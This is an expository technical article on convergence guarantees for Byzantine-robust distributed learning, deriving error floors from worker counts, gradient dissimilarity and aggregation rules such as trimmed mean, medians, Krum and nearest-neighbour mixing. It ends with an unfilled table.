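# Convergence guarantees for distributed learning with dishonest workers: how the number of honest workers and the differences between them set the error floor

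## What does a convergence guarantee promise when some workers are dishonest?

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, called a worker, keeps its own data, such as a hospital's patient records or the messages on a phone. A central server holds the model. Each worker sends the server a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, that give how fast the error on the worker's data would rise if that parameter increased. The server combines the gradients, moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the error, and sends the new model to the workers.

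Distributed learning only works if the workers send real gradients. Hardware breaks, data gets corrupted, and in an open system someone may join to sabotage the result. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds how far training can end from a good model after a given number of steps. Researchers have proved such theorems for systems in which a minority of workers may send anything. But when the honest workers hold different data, part of the error bound remains however long training runs, and its size depends mostly on how many workers are honest and how much their data differ.

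### One bad vector in an average

Distributed gradient descent proceeds in steps. At step $t$ the server sends the current model $\theta_t$ to all $n$ workers. Worker $i$ has a local loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, the model's average error on that worker's own data, and returns the gradient $g_i = \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_t)$. The server averages what it receives and moves the model a little way in the opposite direction:

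$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size.

Four workers are training a model with a single parameter, and three of them send 1, 2 and 3. If the fourth sends 2, the average is 2, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ the parameter falls by 0.2. If the fourth sends −46, the average is −10 and the parameter rises by 1, five times as far and in the wrong direction. The fourth worker can produce any average $U$ by sending $4U - 6$. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single worker has the same control over any weighted average with fixed non-zero weights, for vectors of any length. Giving the dishonest worker a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the server would first have to identify that worker.

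Computer scientists call a dishonest worker Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which a group of generals, some of them traitors, have to reach a common decision. Blanchard and colleagues brought the model into machine learning and kept its worst-case assumptions, so Byzantine workers know the server's rule and everyone else's vectors, and they can collude. A theorem that allows arbitrary vectors covers accidents, such as a stalled process or a skewed sample of data, as well as sabotage, so calling a worker "dishonest" here does not imply intent.

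The usual defence replaces the average with an aggregation rule that limits the influence of outliers. If three honest workers send 1, 2 and 3 and a dishonest one sends −46, the median is 1.5, which is much closer to the honest average of 2 than the overall average of −10 is. The median is still off by 0.5, and an error of that kind can recur at every step of training.

### The honest loss

With no Byzantine workers the goal is to minimise the average of all $n$ local losses. Once $f$ of the workers are Byzantine, $f$ terms of that average mean nothing. A Byzantine worker can report any loss it likes, and it may hold no data at all. Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, points out that the other participants may never learn anything about a faulty participant's cost function. So the theory drops those terms. Write $H$ for the set of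 honest workers, the ones that follow the protocol, and $h = n - f$ for their number. The quantity to minimise is the honest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\in H}\mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$

Most calculations will use a system of $n = 20$ workers, of which $f = 4$ are Byzantine and $h = 16$ are honest. The honest loss is the sum of the honest workers' losses divided by 16. Dividing by 20 would not change the best model, but it would scale every gradient by 0.8 and every squared gradient by 0.64, so the same model's error would seem 36% smaller.

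Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, gave an early formal statement of this goal for a network of agents with no server, and proved that no algorithm can reach it exactly for all convex cost functions when $f > 0$. They then considered a weaker goal, the exact minimum of some weighted average of the honest costs. Even for this goal, no algorithm can guarantee a non-zero weight to more than $h - f$ honest agents, which is 12 of the 16 in the running example. Most work on machine learning instead keeps the equal weights and accepts an approximate answer.

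The server cannot compute the honest loss because it does not know which workers are in $H$. The honest loss appears in the proof and in experiments where the researchers chose which workers are Byzantine. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) compares its methods with an "oracle" that averages over honest workers only, which no real server could run. The natural model to output is the one at the step where the honest gradient was shortest, but the server cannot identify that step. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses an algorithm that instead outputs the model at which the server's own aggregate was shortest, and the proof has to show that this substitute is good enough.

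A guarantee also has to hold whichever workers make up $H$, because the server may be unable to tell which workers are honest. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) contains a construction that shows this, given here with the running example's numbers. Eighteen workers send 0, worker $u$ sends −16 and worker $v$ sends 16. If the Byzantine workers are $v$ and three of the workers that sent 0, the honest average is −16/16 = −1. If they are $u$ and the same three workers, the honest average is 1. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so no rule can tell them apart. An answer of 0 is wrong by 1 in both cases, and any other answer is wrong by more than 1 in one of them. Definitions of robustness in this field therefore require the guarantee to hold for every set of $n - f$ workers. They also require $f < n/2$, since no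 algorithm can guarantee anything against a Byzantine majority.

The ambiguity arises only when the honest workers differ. If they all draw data from one distribution, they share one true loss, so the target is the same whichever sixteen are honest.

The set $H$ is unknown but stays the same throughout training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps keeps an error that grows with the noise in the gradients. If different workers could be Byzantine at each step, the same limit would apply to every method, because the server could learn nothing about a worker's next message from its earlier ones. They suggest registering all participants in advance, so that a Byzantine worker cannot come back under another name.

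### Conditions on the loss and the gradients

The theorems need some conditions, all of which concern the honest workers. The Byzantine ones remain free to do anything.

**Smoothness** means that the gradient changes gradually as the model moves. For a constant $L$ and any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\| .$$

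A gradient gives information about the loss even a short step away only under a condition of this sort. The condition guarantees that one exact gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2/(2L)$.

**An approximate stationary point** is a model at which the honest gradient is nearly zero:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le \varepsilon .$$

A stationary point is the usual target for neural networks because their losses are not convex (bowl-shaped), and finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general. This target is modest, since a stationary point can be a poor local minimum or a saddle from which the loss still falls in some direction.

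**The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition** rules such places out. It requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum $\mathcal{L}_H^*$. For some $\mu > 0$ and every $\theta$,

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_H^*\big).$$

If the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Polyak introduced the condition in 1963. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) showed that it is weaker than most of the conditions that later authors used instead. Together with the decrease per step that smoothness provides, PL gives a two-line proof that each step of size $1/L$ multiplies the remaining gap by at most $1 - \mu/L$. Least-squares regression satisfies PL, and so do some nonconvex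 functions, such as $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$. Typical deep networks do not, because they have stationary points that are not global minima.

**The noise bound σ²** is there because workers rarely compute exact gradients. They estimate them from a small random batch of their data. The theory assumes that the estimate $g_i(\theta)$ is right on average, that its errors are independent across workers, and that

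$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\|^2 \le \sigma^2 .$$

This measures how much one worker's estimates vary around that worker's own true gradient, and it excludes differences between workers.

### How far honest workers differ

The simplest measure of those differences is a constant $G^2$ that bounds, at every model, the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average. Suppose eight of the running example's honest workers have the loss $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and the other eight have $\frac12(\theta+1)^2$. Their gradients are $\theta-1$ and $\theta+1$, the average is $\theta$, and every worker's gradient is at distance 1 from the average for every $\theta$. So $G^2 = 1$ in the rest of the running example.

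Most of the earlier theory relied on a constant bound, which fails on least-squares regression, one of the most basic tasks in statistics. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two honest workers, one parameter $\theta$ and a data point each. Worker 1 has an input of 1 and a target of 0, so its squared-error loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its gradient is $\theta$. Worker 2 has an input of 0 and a target of 1, so its prediction and its gradient are 0 for every $\theta$. The average gradient is $\theta/2$, each worker's gradient is $|\theta|/2$ away from it, and the variance is $\theta^2/4$. The variance is 1 at $\theta = 2$ and 100 at $\theta = 20$, and it grows without limit. No finite $G^2$ covers every model, so a theorem that assumes one does not apply to this problem.

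The repair lets the differences grow with the average gradient. Honest workers satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every $\theta$,

$$\frac1h\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

In the two-worker problem the squared average gradient is also $\theta^2/4$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. This fits Ruan and colleagues' interpretation of the constants, in which $G$ reflects how far apart the workers' best models are and $B$ reflects how much their gradients differ in scale. Here $\theta = 0$ is a best model for both workers, but one has a steep loss and the other a flat one.

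For convex, smooth local losses whose average satisfies PL, *Robust Distributed Learning* also gives explicit values for $G^2$ and $B^2$. $G^2$ can be twice the mean squared length of the honest gradients at the honest optimum, and $B^2$ can be $2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant among the honest workers. On the two-worker problem, this gives $G^2 = 0$, which is exact. It also gives $B^2 = 3$ when $B^2 = 1$ would be enough, so the formula for $B^2$ is valid but can be loose.

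The condition comes from federated learning, the branch of distributed learning in which the data stay on users' devices. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) introduced it in a slightly different form. It bounds the mean squared length of the gradients, while the formula above bounds their mean squared distance from the average. The $B^2$ in *SCAFFOLD* therefore equals $1 + B^2$ in the notation used here, and the smallest $B$ it allows, $B = 1$, corresponds to $B = 0$ here.

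### Reading a guarantee

A general result on gradient descent with faulty updates shows where the terms of a guarantee come from. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split each update into the true gradient, a systematic error called the bias, and random noise that averages to zero. Let $\zeta^2$ bound the squared length of the bias and $v$ the variance of the noise. Smoothness then implies that a step of size $\gamma \le 1/L$ lowers the expected loss by at least

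$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)\|^2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\zeta^2 - \frac{\gamma^2 L}{2}v .$$

Now add this up over $T$ steps. The loss cannot fall by more in total than $\Delta_0$, its initial distance from the minimum. Rearranging gives a bound on the squared honest gradient, averaged over the steps:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + \gamma L v + \zeta^2 .$$

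The term with $T$ shrinks as training goes on. The noise term, $\gamma L v$, is the variance part of the error. It does not depend on $T$, but a smaller step size or averaging over more honest workers reduces it. For example, the average of sixteen independent estimates, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/16$. The bias part, $\zeta^2$, does not depend on $T$ or $\gamma$, and it is the error floor.

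In the running example, let the update be the honest average plus a fixed error of squared length 0.1. Let $\Delta_0 = 10$, $L = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, so that $v = 4/16 = 0.25$.

| Step size γ | Steps T | Term that shrinks with T | Noise term | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.127 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.1225 |
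| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.1027 |

Ten thousand times as many steps, together with a smaller step size, cut the total from 0.325 to 0.1027. No change to the first two columns will take it below 0.1. The update is the honest gradient plus the bias, and the model stops moving when the update is zero. Training therefore settles where the honest gradient exactly cancels the bias, and the squared length of the honest gradient there is 0.1.

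In a system with Byzantine workers, the bias is the amount by which the aggregation rule misses the honest average. For such systems the analysis by Ruan and colleagues arrives at the same shape. Leaving out constant factors, and with $B = 0$, their bound for the basic method is

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + \frac{\gamma L\sigma^2}{h} + \kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2),$$

where $\kappa$ is a number that measures how well the aggregation rule recovers the honest average. The gradient noise $\sigma^2$ appears twice. Once it is ordinary variance, divided by $h$ and multiplied by a step size that can shrink. The second time it sits in the floor, next to $G^2$. Noise scatters the honest vectors, a robust rule misses their average by an amount that grows with the scatter, and so some of the noise ends up as bias. A positive $B$ makes matters worse, because it divides the whole bound by roughly $1 - \kappa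 B^2$.

All these bounds are on the gradient, and a small gradient need not mean a small loss. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example with one parameter $x$ and a loss equal to $|x|$ when $|x| > 1$. For $x > 1$ the true gradient is 1, and a constant bias of −2 turns it into −1. A model that starts there moves right at every update, and its loss rises without limit. The squared gradient never exceeds 1, which is below the floor of $\zeta^2 = 4$, so the guarantee holds even though training fails.

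The PL condition closes this gap by turning a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the squared gradient into a bound of $\varepsilon/(2\mu)$ on how far the loss is above its minimum. For the floor of 0.1 in the table, $\mu = 0.5$ would keep the model's loss within 0.1 of the best honest loss. With a much flatter loss, say $\mu = 0.01$, the same floor allows the model's loss to be 5 above the best, which is half the difference at the start of training.

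## How closely can the server recover the honest workers' average?

In the bound by Ruan and colleagues, the error floor is κ times the spread of the honest gradients. The smallest possible κ depends on the aggregation rule, but no rule can bring it below a limit that depends only on the numbers of honest and Byzantine workers.

### One inequality for every possible honest set

The definition of κ comes from *Fixing by Mixing*, in which Allouah and colleagues call a rule $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, whatever vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the workers send, its output $y$ satisfies

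$$\|y-\bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\,V_S$$

for every set $S$ of $n-f$ workers. Here $\bar x_S$ is the average of the vectors from $S$, and $V_S$ is their variance, which is their mean squared distance from that average. The left side is the squared distance by which the rule misses the average. With κ = 1, for instance, the output is never more than one standard deviation from the honest average. If the honest vectors all agree, the variance is zero and the output has to equal their common value.

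The inequality covers every $S$ because the server cannot tell which workers are honest. If it had to hold only for workers 1 to 16, a rule that always averages those workers would satisfy it with κ = 0, although a single Byzantine worker among them could move the output arbitrarily far. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, there are 4,845 possible honest sets, and the output has to be close enough to the average of each one.

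Earlier definitions measured the spread of the honest vectors differently. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) measures it by the largest distance between any two honest vectors, and requires the output to be within λ times that distance of the average. One unusual honest worker can make this distance very large. If fifteen honest workers send 0 and one sends 16, the largest distance is 16, but the variance is 15, which is a standard deviation of about 3.9. The smallest λ that any rule can have in the running example is 1/4, which allows a miss of 4. A κ of 1/3 allows a miss of √(15/3), or about 2.2.

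*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) instead uses $\rho^2$, a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. Its "agnostic robust aggregator" has an expected squared error of at most $c\,(f/n)\,\rho^2$, and the server does not need to know $\rho$. Allouah and colleagues prove that every $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule meets both earlier definitions, with $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$ and $c = \kappa n/(2f)$. Deriving $\lambda$ from $\kappa$ also gives tighter bounds. For the median of each coordinate in the running example, it gives $\lambda = 1.9$, while the direct analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues gives $\lambda = 5$ once the model has 64 parameters or more.

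### No rule gets below f/(h − f)

One number per worker is enough to prove the limit. Suppose $n-f$ workers send 0 and $f$ workers send 1, so in the running example sixteen send 0 and four send 1.

Suppose first that the workers who sent 0 are the honest ones. Their average and variance are both 0, so the inequality holds only if the rule outputs 0.

Now suppose that the workers who sent 1 are honest, along with $n-2f$ of those who sent 0. The server receives exactly the same numbers, so the output is still 0. The honest average, however, is now $f/(n-f)$, so the squared error is

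$$\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2 .$$

A share $p = f/(n-f)$ of the honest numbers are ones and the rest are zeros, so their variance is $p(1-p)$, which equals

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{n-2f}{n-f} = \frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2} .$$

κ can be no smaller than the ratio of the squared error to the variance:

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{f^2}{f(n-2f)} = \frac{f}{n-2f} = \frac{f}{h-f} .$$

In the running example the error is 1/4, the squared error is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so κ ≥ 1/3.

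The denominator $h-f$ is how many more honest workers there are than Byzantine ones. With four Byzantine workers, the limit is 4 if there are five honest workers, 1/3 if there are sixteen and 0.043 if there are ninety-six. If $h \le f$, no finite κ exists, because the honest workers could all be among those who sent 0 or all among those who sent 1, and the rule would have to output both values.

### Trimming and taking medians, one coordinate at a time

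Two of the most common rules treat each coordinate of the vectors, that is, each model parameter, separately. The **coordinate-wise trimmed mean** sorts the $n$ numbers for a parameter, discards the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest. The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle number. Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is robust with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{h-f}\left(1+\frac{f}{h-f}\right),$$

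which is 2.7 in the running example. For the median they prove $\kappa = 4\left(1+\frac{f}{h-f}\right)^2$, or 7.1.

Both numbers are upper bounds, so the true coefficients could be lower. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines the true coefficient κ* as the largest ratio of squared error to variance over all inputs and all honest sets. It lists the exact value of κ* for the trimmed mean and the medians as an open problem. A direct argument gives the exact value for the two coordinate-wise rules. Squared errors and variances both add up across coordinates, so it is enough to study the case where each worker sends one number.

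Start with the trimmed mean in the running example. Raising one worker's number never lowers the output, so four Byzantine workers push the output up the most by sending four enormous numbers. The rule discards those four and also the four smallest honest numbers. The output is then the average of the twelve largest honest numbers. Say this is a distance $D$ above the average of all sixteen. The four discarded honest numbers must then average $3D$ below it, so the variance is at least

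$$\frac{12\,D^2 + 4\,(3D)^2}{16} = 3D^2 .$$

Hence $D^2$ is at most a third of the variance, and the same bound holds for a push downwards. The trimmed mean's coefficient is exactly 1/3. For general $f$ and $h$, the argument gives a coefficient of $f/(h-f)$, so no rule has a better worst case.

If the server takes the median and the four Byzantine workers send enormous numbers, the output is the midpoint between the tenth and eleventh smallest honest numbers. That midpoint is no higher than the average of the seven largest honest numbers. If those seven average $D$ above the honest average, the other nine average $7D/9$ below it, and the variance is at least $7D^2/9$. The squared error is therefore at most 9/7 of the variance, a coefficient of about 1.29. The error reaches this bound when seven honest workers and the four Byzantine workers send 1 and the other nine honest workers send 0.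 The median is then 1 and the honest average is 7/16.

At this size, the published bounds are eight times too high for the trimmed mean and more than five times too high for the median. The median has a worse coefficient because it uses only the middle of the list, while the trimmed mean averages twelve numbers, which partly cancels the honest workers' differences.

### Rules that compare whole vectors

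The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all $n$ vectors. It has no closed formula, so servers approximate it in several passes. Its proof is a comparison of total distances. Let $D$ be the distance from the honest average to the geometric median, and let $R$ be the sum of the sixteen honest vectors' distances from their average. Moving from the honest average to the geometric median brings the four Byzantine vectors closer by at most $4D$ in total. It also raises the honest vectors' total distance from $R$ to at least $16D - R$. The total over all twenty cannot rise, because the geometric median minimises it, so

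$$16D - 2R \le 4D, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad D \le R/6 .$$

$R$ is at most sixteen standard deviations of the honest vectors, so $D$ is at most 8/3 standard deviations. Squaring this gives κ = 64/9, about 7.1, which matches the published bound for the coordinate-wise median. The two medians are the same for vectors with one coordinate, so the geometric median's true coefficient is at least 1.29. Its exact value between 1.29 and 7.1 for longer vectors is an open question.

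**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, outputs the received vector with the lowest score. A vector's score is its average squared distance to its $n-f$ nearest vectors, counting itself. Let $V$ be the variance of the $n-f$ honest vectors. The average squared distance between two honest vectors, counting each vector's zero distance to itself, is $2V$. An honest vector's $n-f$ nearest vectors are at least as close to it, on average, as the $n-f$ honest vectors are, so the average honest score is at most $2V$, and so is the lowest score.

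The next step uses overlap. Of the twenty vectors, sixteen are the chosen vector's neighbours and sixteen are honest, so at least twelve are both. These twelve link the chosen vector to the honest average. For any $\alpha>0$, the inequality $\|a+b\|^2 \le (1+\alpha)\|a\|^2 + (1+1/\alpha)\|b\|^2$ turns the two short distances into a bound on the whole:

$$D^2 \;\le\; \frac{16}{12}\Big[(1+\alpha)\,2V + \Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)V\Big].$$

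Allouah and colleagues in effect set α = 1, which gives κ = 8. Bareilles and colleagues choose the best value, $\alpha = 1/\sqrt2$, and get $\kappa = (\sqrt2+1)^2\cdot\frac{16}{12} \approx 7.8$. They also construct an input of eleven zeros and nine ones on which Krum's ratio is 1.29.

Krum and the two medians can output a value far from the honest workers' average, even when there are many honest workers. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with an odd number of workers, none of them Byzantine, who alternately send 1 and −1. The average is nearly 0, but all three rules output 1 or −1. Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least 1/3 for these rules whenever $f \ge 1$, however many honest workers there are, while the limit $f/(h-f)$ goes to zero as $h$ grows.

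**MultiKrum** reduces this problem by outputting the average of the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores. Many practitioners prefer it to Krum. Farhadkhani and colleagues bounded its λ in 2022, and Bareilles and colleagues later bounded its κ directly. For $m = n-f = 16$, Bareilles and colleagues prove that the coefficient is at least 1.33 and at most 4.4. Their upper bound improves on Krum's only when $m$ is large enough, at least 10 in the running example.

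**Centred clipping** starts from a guess $v$ of the honest average. It shortens every difference $x_i - v$ that is longer than a radius $\tau$, and adds the average of the results to the guess:

$$v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

A Byzantine worker can contribute at most $\tau/n$ to the shift. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists a coefficient of $18\sqrt2\,(f/n)\sqrt h$, which is about 20 in the running example. At a fixed Byzantine fraction, this coefficient grows with the number of honest workers.

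That coefficient can hold only if the guess or the radius adapts to the honest vectors. If both are fixed and all sixteen honest vectors are equal but lie farther than $\tau$ from $v$, the output cannot reach them even though their variance is zero. Similarly, Farhadkhani and colleagues left centred clipping out of their comparison because it requires knowing the gradient noise σ in advance and starting from a guess whose error has a known bound.

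### Mixing the vectors first

All these bounds scale with the variance of the honest vectors, so another way to reduce the error is to make the vectors more alike before aggregating them.

**Bucketing**, from Karimireddy and colleagues, shuffles the $n$ vectors at random, splits them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and passes the averages to an ordinary aggregation rule. The expected squared distance between two averages of honest vectors is $s$ times smaller than between two honest vectors. But one Byzantine vector corrupts its group's average, so the Byzantine fraction can rise by a factor of $s$.

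In the running example, groups of two give ten averages. The four Byzantine vectors land in four different groups with a probability of 69%, so the corrupted share usually doubles, from 20% of the vectors to 40% of the averages. Groups of three give only seven averages, and four corrupted ones would be a majority. A guarantee that holds for every shuffle therefore requires $s \le n/(2f)$, which here means groups of at most two.

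Whether averaging inputs in pairs reduces the error depends on the aggregation rule. When pairing turns four bad inputs out of twenty into four out of ten, the trimmed mean's exact coefficient rises sixfold, from 1/3 to 2, which outweighs the halved variance. The coordinate-wise median's coefficient rises only from 1.29 to 2, so pairing slightly reduces its error on average. For Krum, the original theorem does not cover pairs. It requires a Byzantine fraction below 1/4 after bucketing, and since the fraction is already 1/5, the only group size it allows is one.

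**Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM)**, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each vector by the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, counting itself. If a rule has coefficient κ, they prove that the same rule after NNM has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

The proof again relies on overlap with the honest set. An honest vector's sixteen nearest vectors include at most four Byzantine vectors and leave out at most four honest ones, so the mixed vector differs from the honest average by at most eight terms, each divided by 16. Any Byzantine vectors included are also at least as close as the honest vectors they displaced. It follows that the variance of the mixed honest vectors plus the squared shift of their average is at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance. When Byzantine workers are rare, this factor is small and mixing removes most of the variance.

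Bucketing groups vectors at random, regardless of their values. An unlucky shuffle can put identical vectors together, which leaves the variance unchanged. The variance reduction therefore holds only on average over shuffles, and Byzantine workers can do the most damage in the unlucky steps. NNM groups vectors by distance, so the same vectors always give the same result and the bound holds at every step. This takes more computation, because the server has to measure the distance between every pair of vectors, which is 190 pairs for twenty workers.

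Allouah and colleagues compared NNM with bucketing while training an image classifier with 17 workers, two of them Byzantine. At each step, they divided the distance between the aggregate and the honest average by the standard deviation of the honest vectors. This ratio was consistently lower with NNM under both attacks they plotted.

### What the constants amount to with twenty workers

Researchers call a rule order-optimal if its κ stays within some constant multiple, however large, of the limit $f/(h-f)$ as the Byzantine fraction shrinks. Krum and the medians do not qualify, because their coefficients stay above 1/3 while the limit goes to zero, but Krum does qualify when it is applied after NNM. The table gives the proven upper bounds for four Byzantine workers among 20 and among 1,000, and what is known about the true coefficient with 20 workers.

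| Rule | Proven bound, n = 20 | True coefficient, n = 20 | Proven bound, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | – | 0.33 | 0.004 (the limit itself) |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | exactly 0.33 | 0.024 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.1 | exactly 1.29 | 4.0 |
| Geometric median | 7.1 | at least 1.29 | 4.0 |
| Krum | 8.0, now 7.8 | at least 1.29 | 6.0, now 5.9 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | 4.4 | at least 1.33 | 1.2 |
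| Centred clipping | 20 | at least 0.33 | 3.2 |
| NNM, then Krum | 18 | at least 0.33 | 0.23 |

With 1,000 workers, NNM cuts Krum's bound from 6.0 to 0.23, as the theory claims. With 20 workers, it raises the bound from 8 to 18, because the factor $8f/(n-f)$ is 2 at this size and NNM changes any κ to $2(\kappa+1)$, which is always larger. The bound also rises from 7.1 to 16 for the medians and from 2.7 to 7.3 for the trimmed mean. NNM lowers Krum's bound only if fewer than about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. Krum's bound after NNM is about 55 times the limit at both sizes, which still counts as "order-optimal" because the term only requires a bound to be within a constant multiple of the limit.

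These numbers are upper bounds, so they do not show that NNM does harm with twenty workers. The trimmed mean's published bound is eight times its true coefficient, and Krum's true coefficient after NNM could be anywhere from 0.33 to 18. At this size, differences between the rules' published coefficients partly reflect how loose each bound is.

Even the true coefficient describes a rule only by its worst input. The trimmed mean is already at the limit, so no preprocessing can improve its worst case. Yet Allouah and colleagues found that NNM made the trimmed mean clearly more accurate in their experiments. They suggest that analyzing average inputs might explain the gain.

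## How do differences between honest workers become an error floor?

The robustness coefficient κ limits how far one aggregate can be from the honest average. This error recurs at every training step, and the errors need not cancel. When workers compute exact gradients, a short calculation shows how much of the error remains.

### The calculation with exact gradients

Robust gradient descent replaces the average in distributed gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. At step $t$, the server moves the model to $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma R_t$, where $R_t$ is the rule's output. The proof below comes from *Robust Distributed Learning* by Allouah and colleagues. Here $\nabla_t$ denotes the honest gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)$.

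Smoothness limits how much the honest loss can change in one step:

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t) \;\le\; -\gamma\,\langle \nabla_t, R_t\rangle + \frac{\gamma^2 L}{2}\|R_t\|^2 .$$

The inner product measures how well the aggregate lines up with the honest gradient. The identity $\langle a,b\rangle = \frac12(\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-\|a-b\|^2)$ rewrites the right-hand side so that the aggregation error appears by itself:

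$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla_t\|^2 \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}(1-\gamma L)\|R_t\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\|R_t-\nabla_t\|^2 .$$

With $\gamma = 1/L$ the middle term is zero, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla_t\|^2 + \frac{1}{2L}\|R_t-\nabla_t\|^2 .$$

So the loss falls whenever the aggregation error is shorter than the honest gradient. The definition of κ bounds that error by κ times the variance of the honest gradients, and $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity bounds the variance:

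$$\|R_t-\nabla_t\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{h}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_t)-\nabla_t\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\|\nabla_t\|^2 .$$

This is the only line of the proof that involves the Byzantine workers. Substituting it and multiplying by $2L$ gives

$$(1-\kappa B^2)\,\|\nabla_t\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2 + 2L\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1})\big).$$

Now average over $T$ steps. Each loss cancels against the next, so the differences add up to at most the initial gap $\Delta_0$. If $\kappa B^2 < 1$, dividing by $1-\kappa B^2$ gives the guarantee:

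$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla_t\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\Delta_0}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

The first term is the error floor. The honest gradient shrinks during training, but the part of the aggregation error that comes from $G$ does not. The proof guarantees progress only while $\|\nabla_t\|^2$ is above the floor. Below it, the error can be larger than the gradient, so a step can increase the loss.

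The constant $B$ instead produces an error proportional to the gradient, which cancels a fixed share of the progress at every step. If $\kappa B^2 \ge 1$, the error can cancel all the progress, however large the gradient is, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### The floor in terms of worker counts

No rule has a κ below $f/(h-f)$. With that value the floor becomes

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} \;=\; \frac{f\,G^2}{h-(1+B^2)f}.$$

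When Allouah and colleagues published this result, they knew of no rule whose coefficient equals the limit, so they could match the best floor only up to a constant, and only for smaller Byzantine fractions. The trimmed mean's coefficient, derived in the previous section, is $f/(h-f)$, so robust gradient descent with the trimmed mean matches the best floor exactly.

The table uses the running example's numbers, with four Byzantine workers, sixteen honest ones, $G^2=1$, $L=1$ and $\Delta_0=10$. The last column uses the trimmed mean's published coefficient of 2.7.

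| B² | κB² | Floor | Steps until the other term is 0.01 | Floor with published κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
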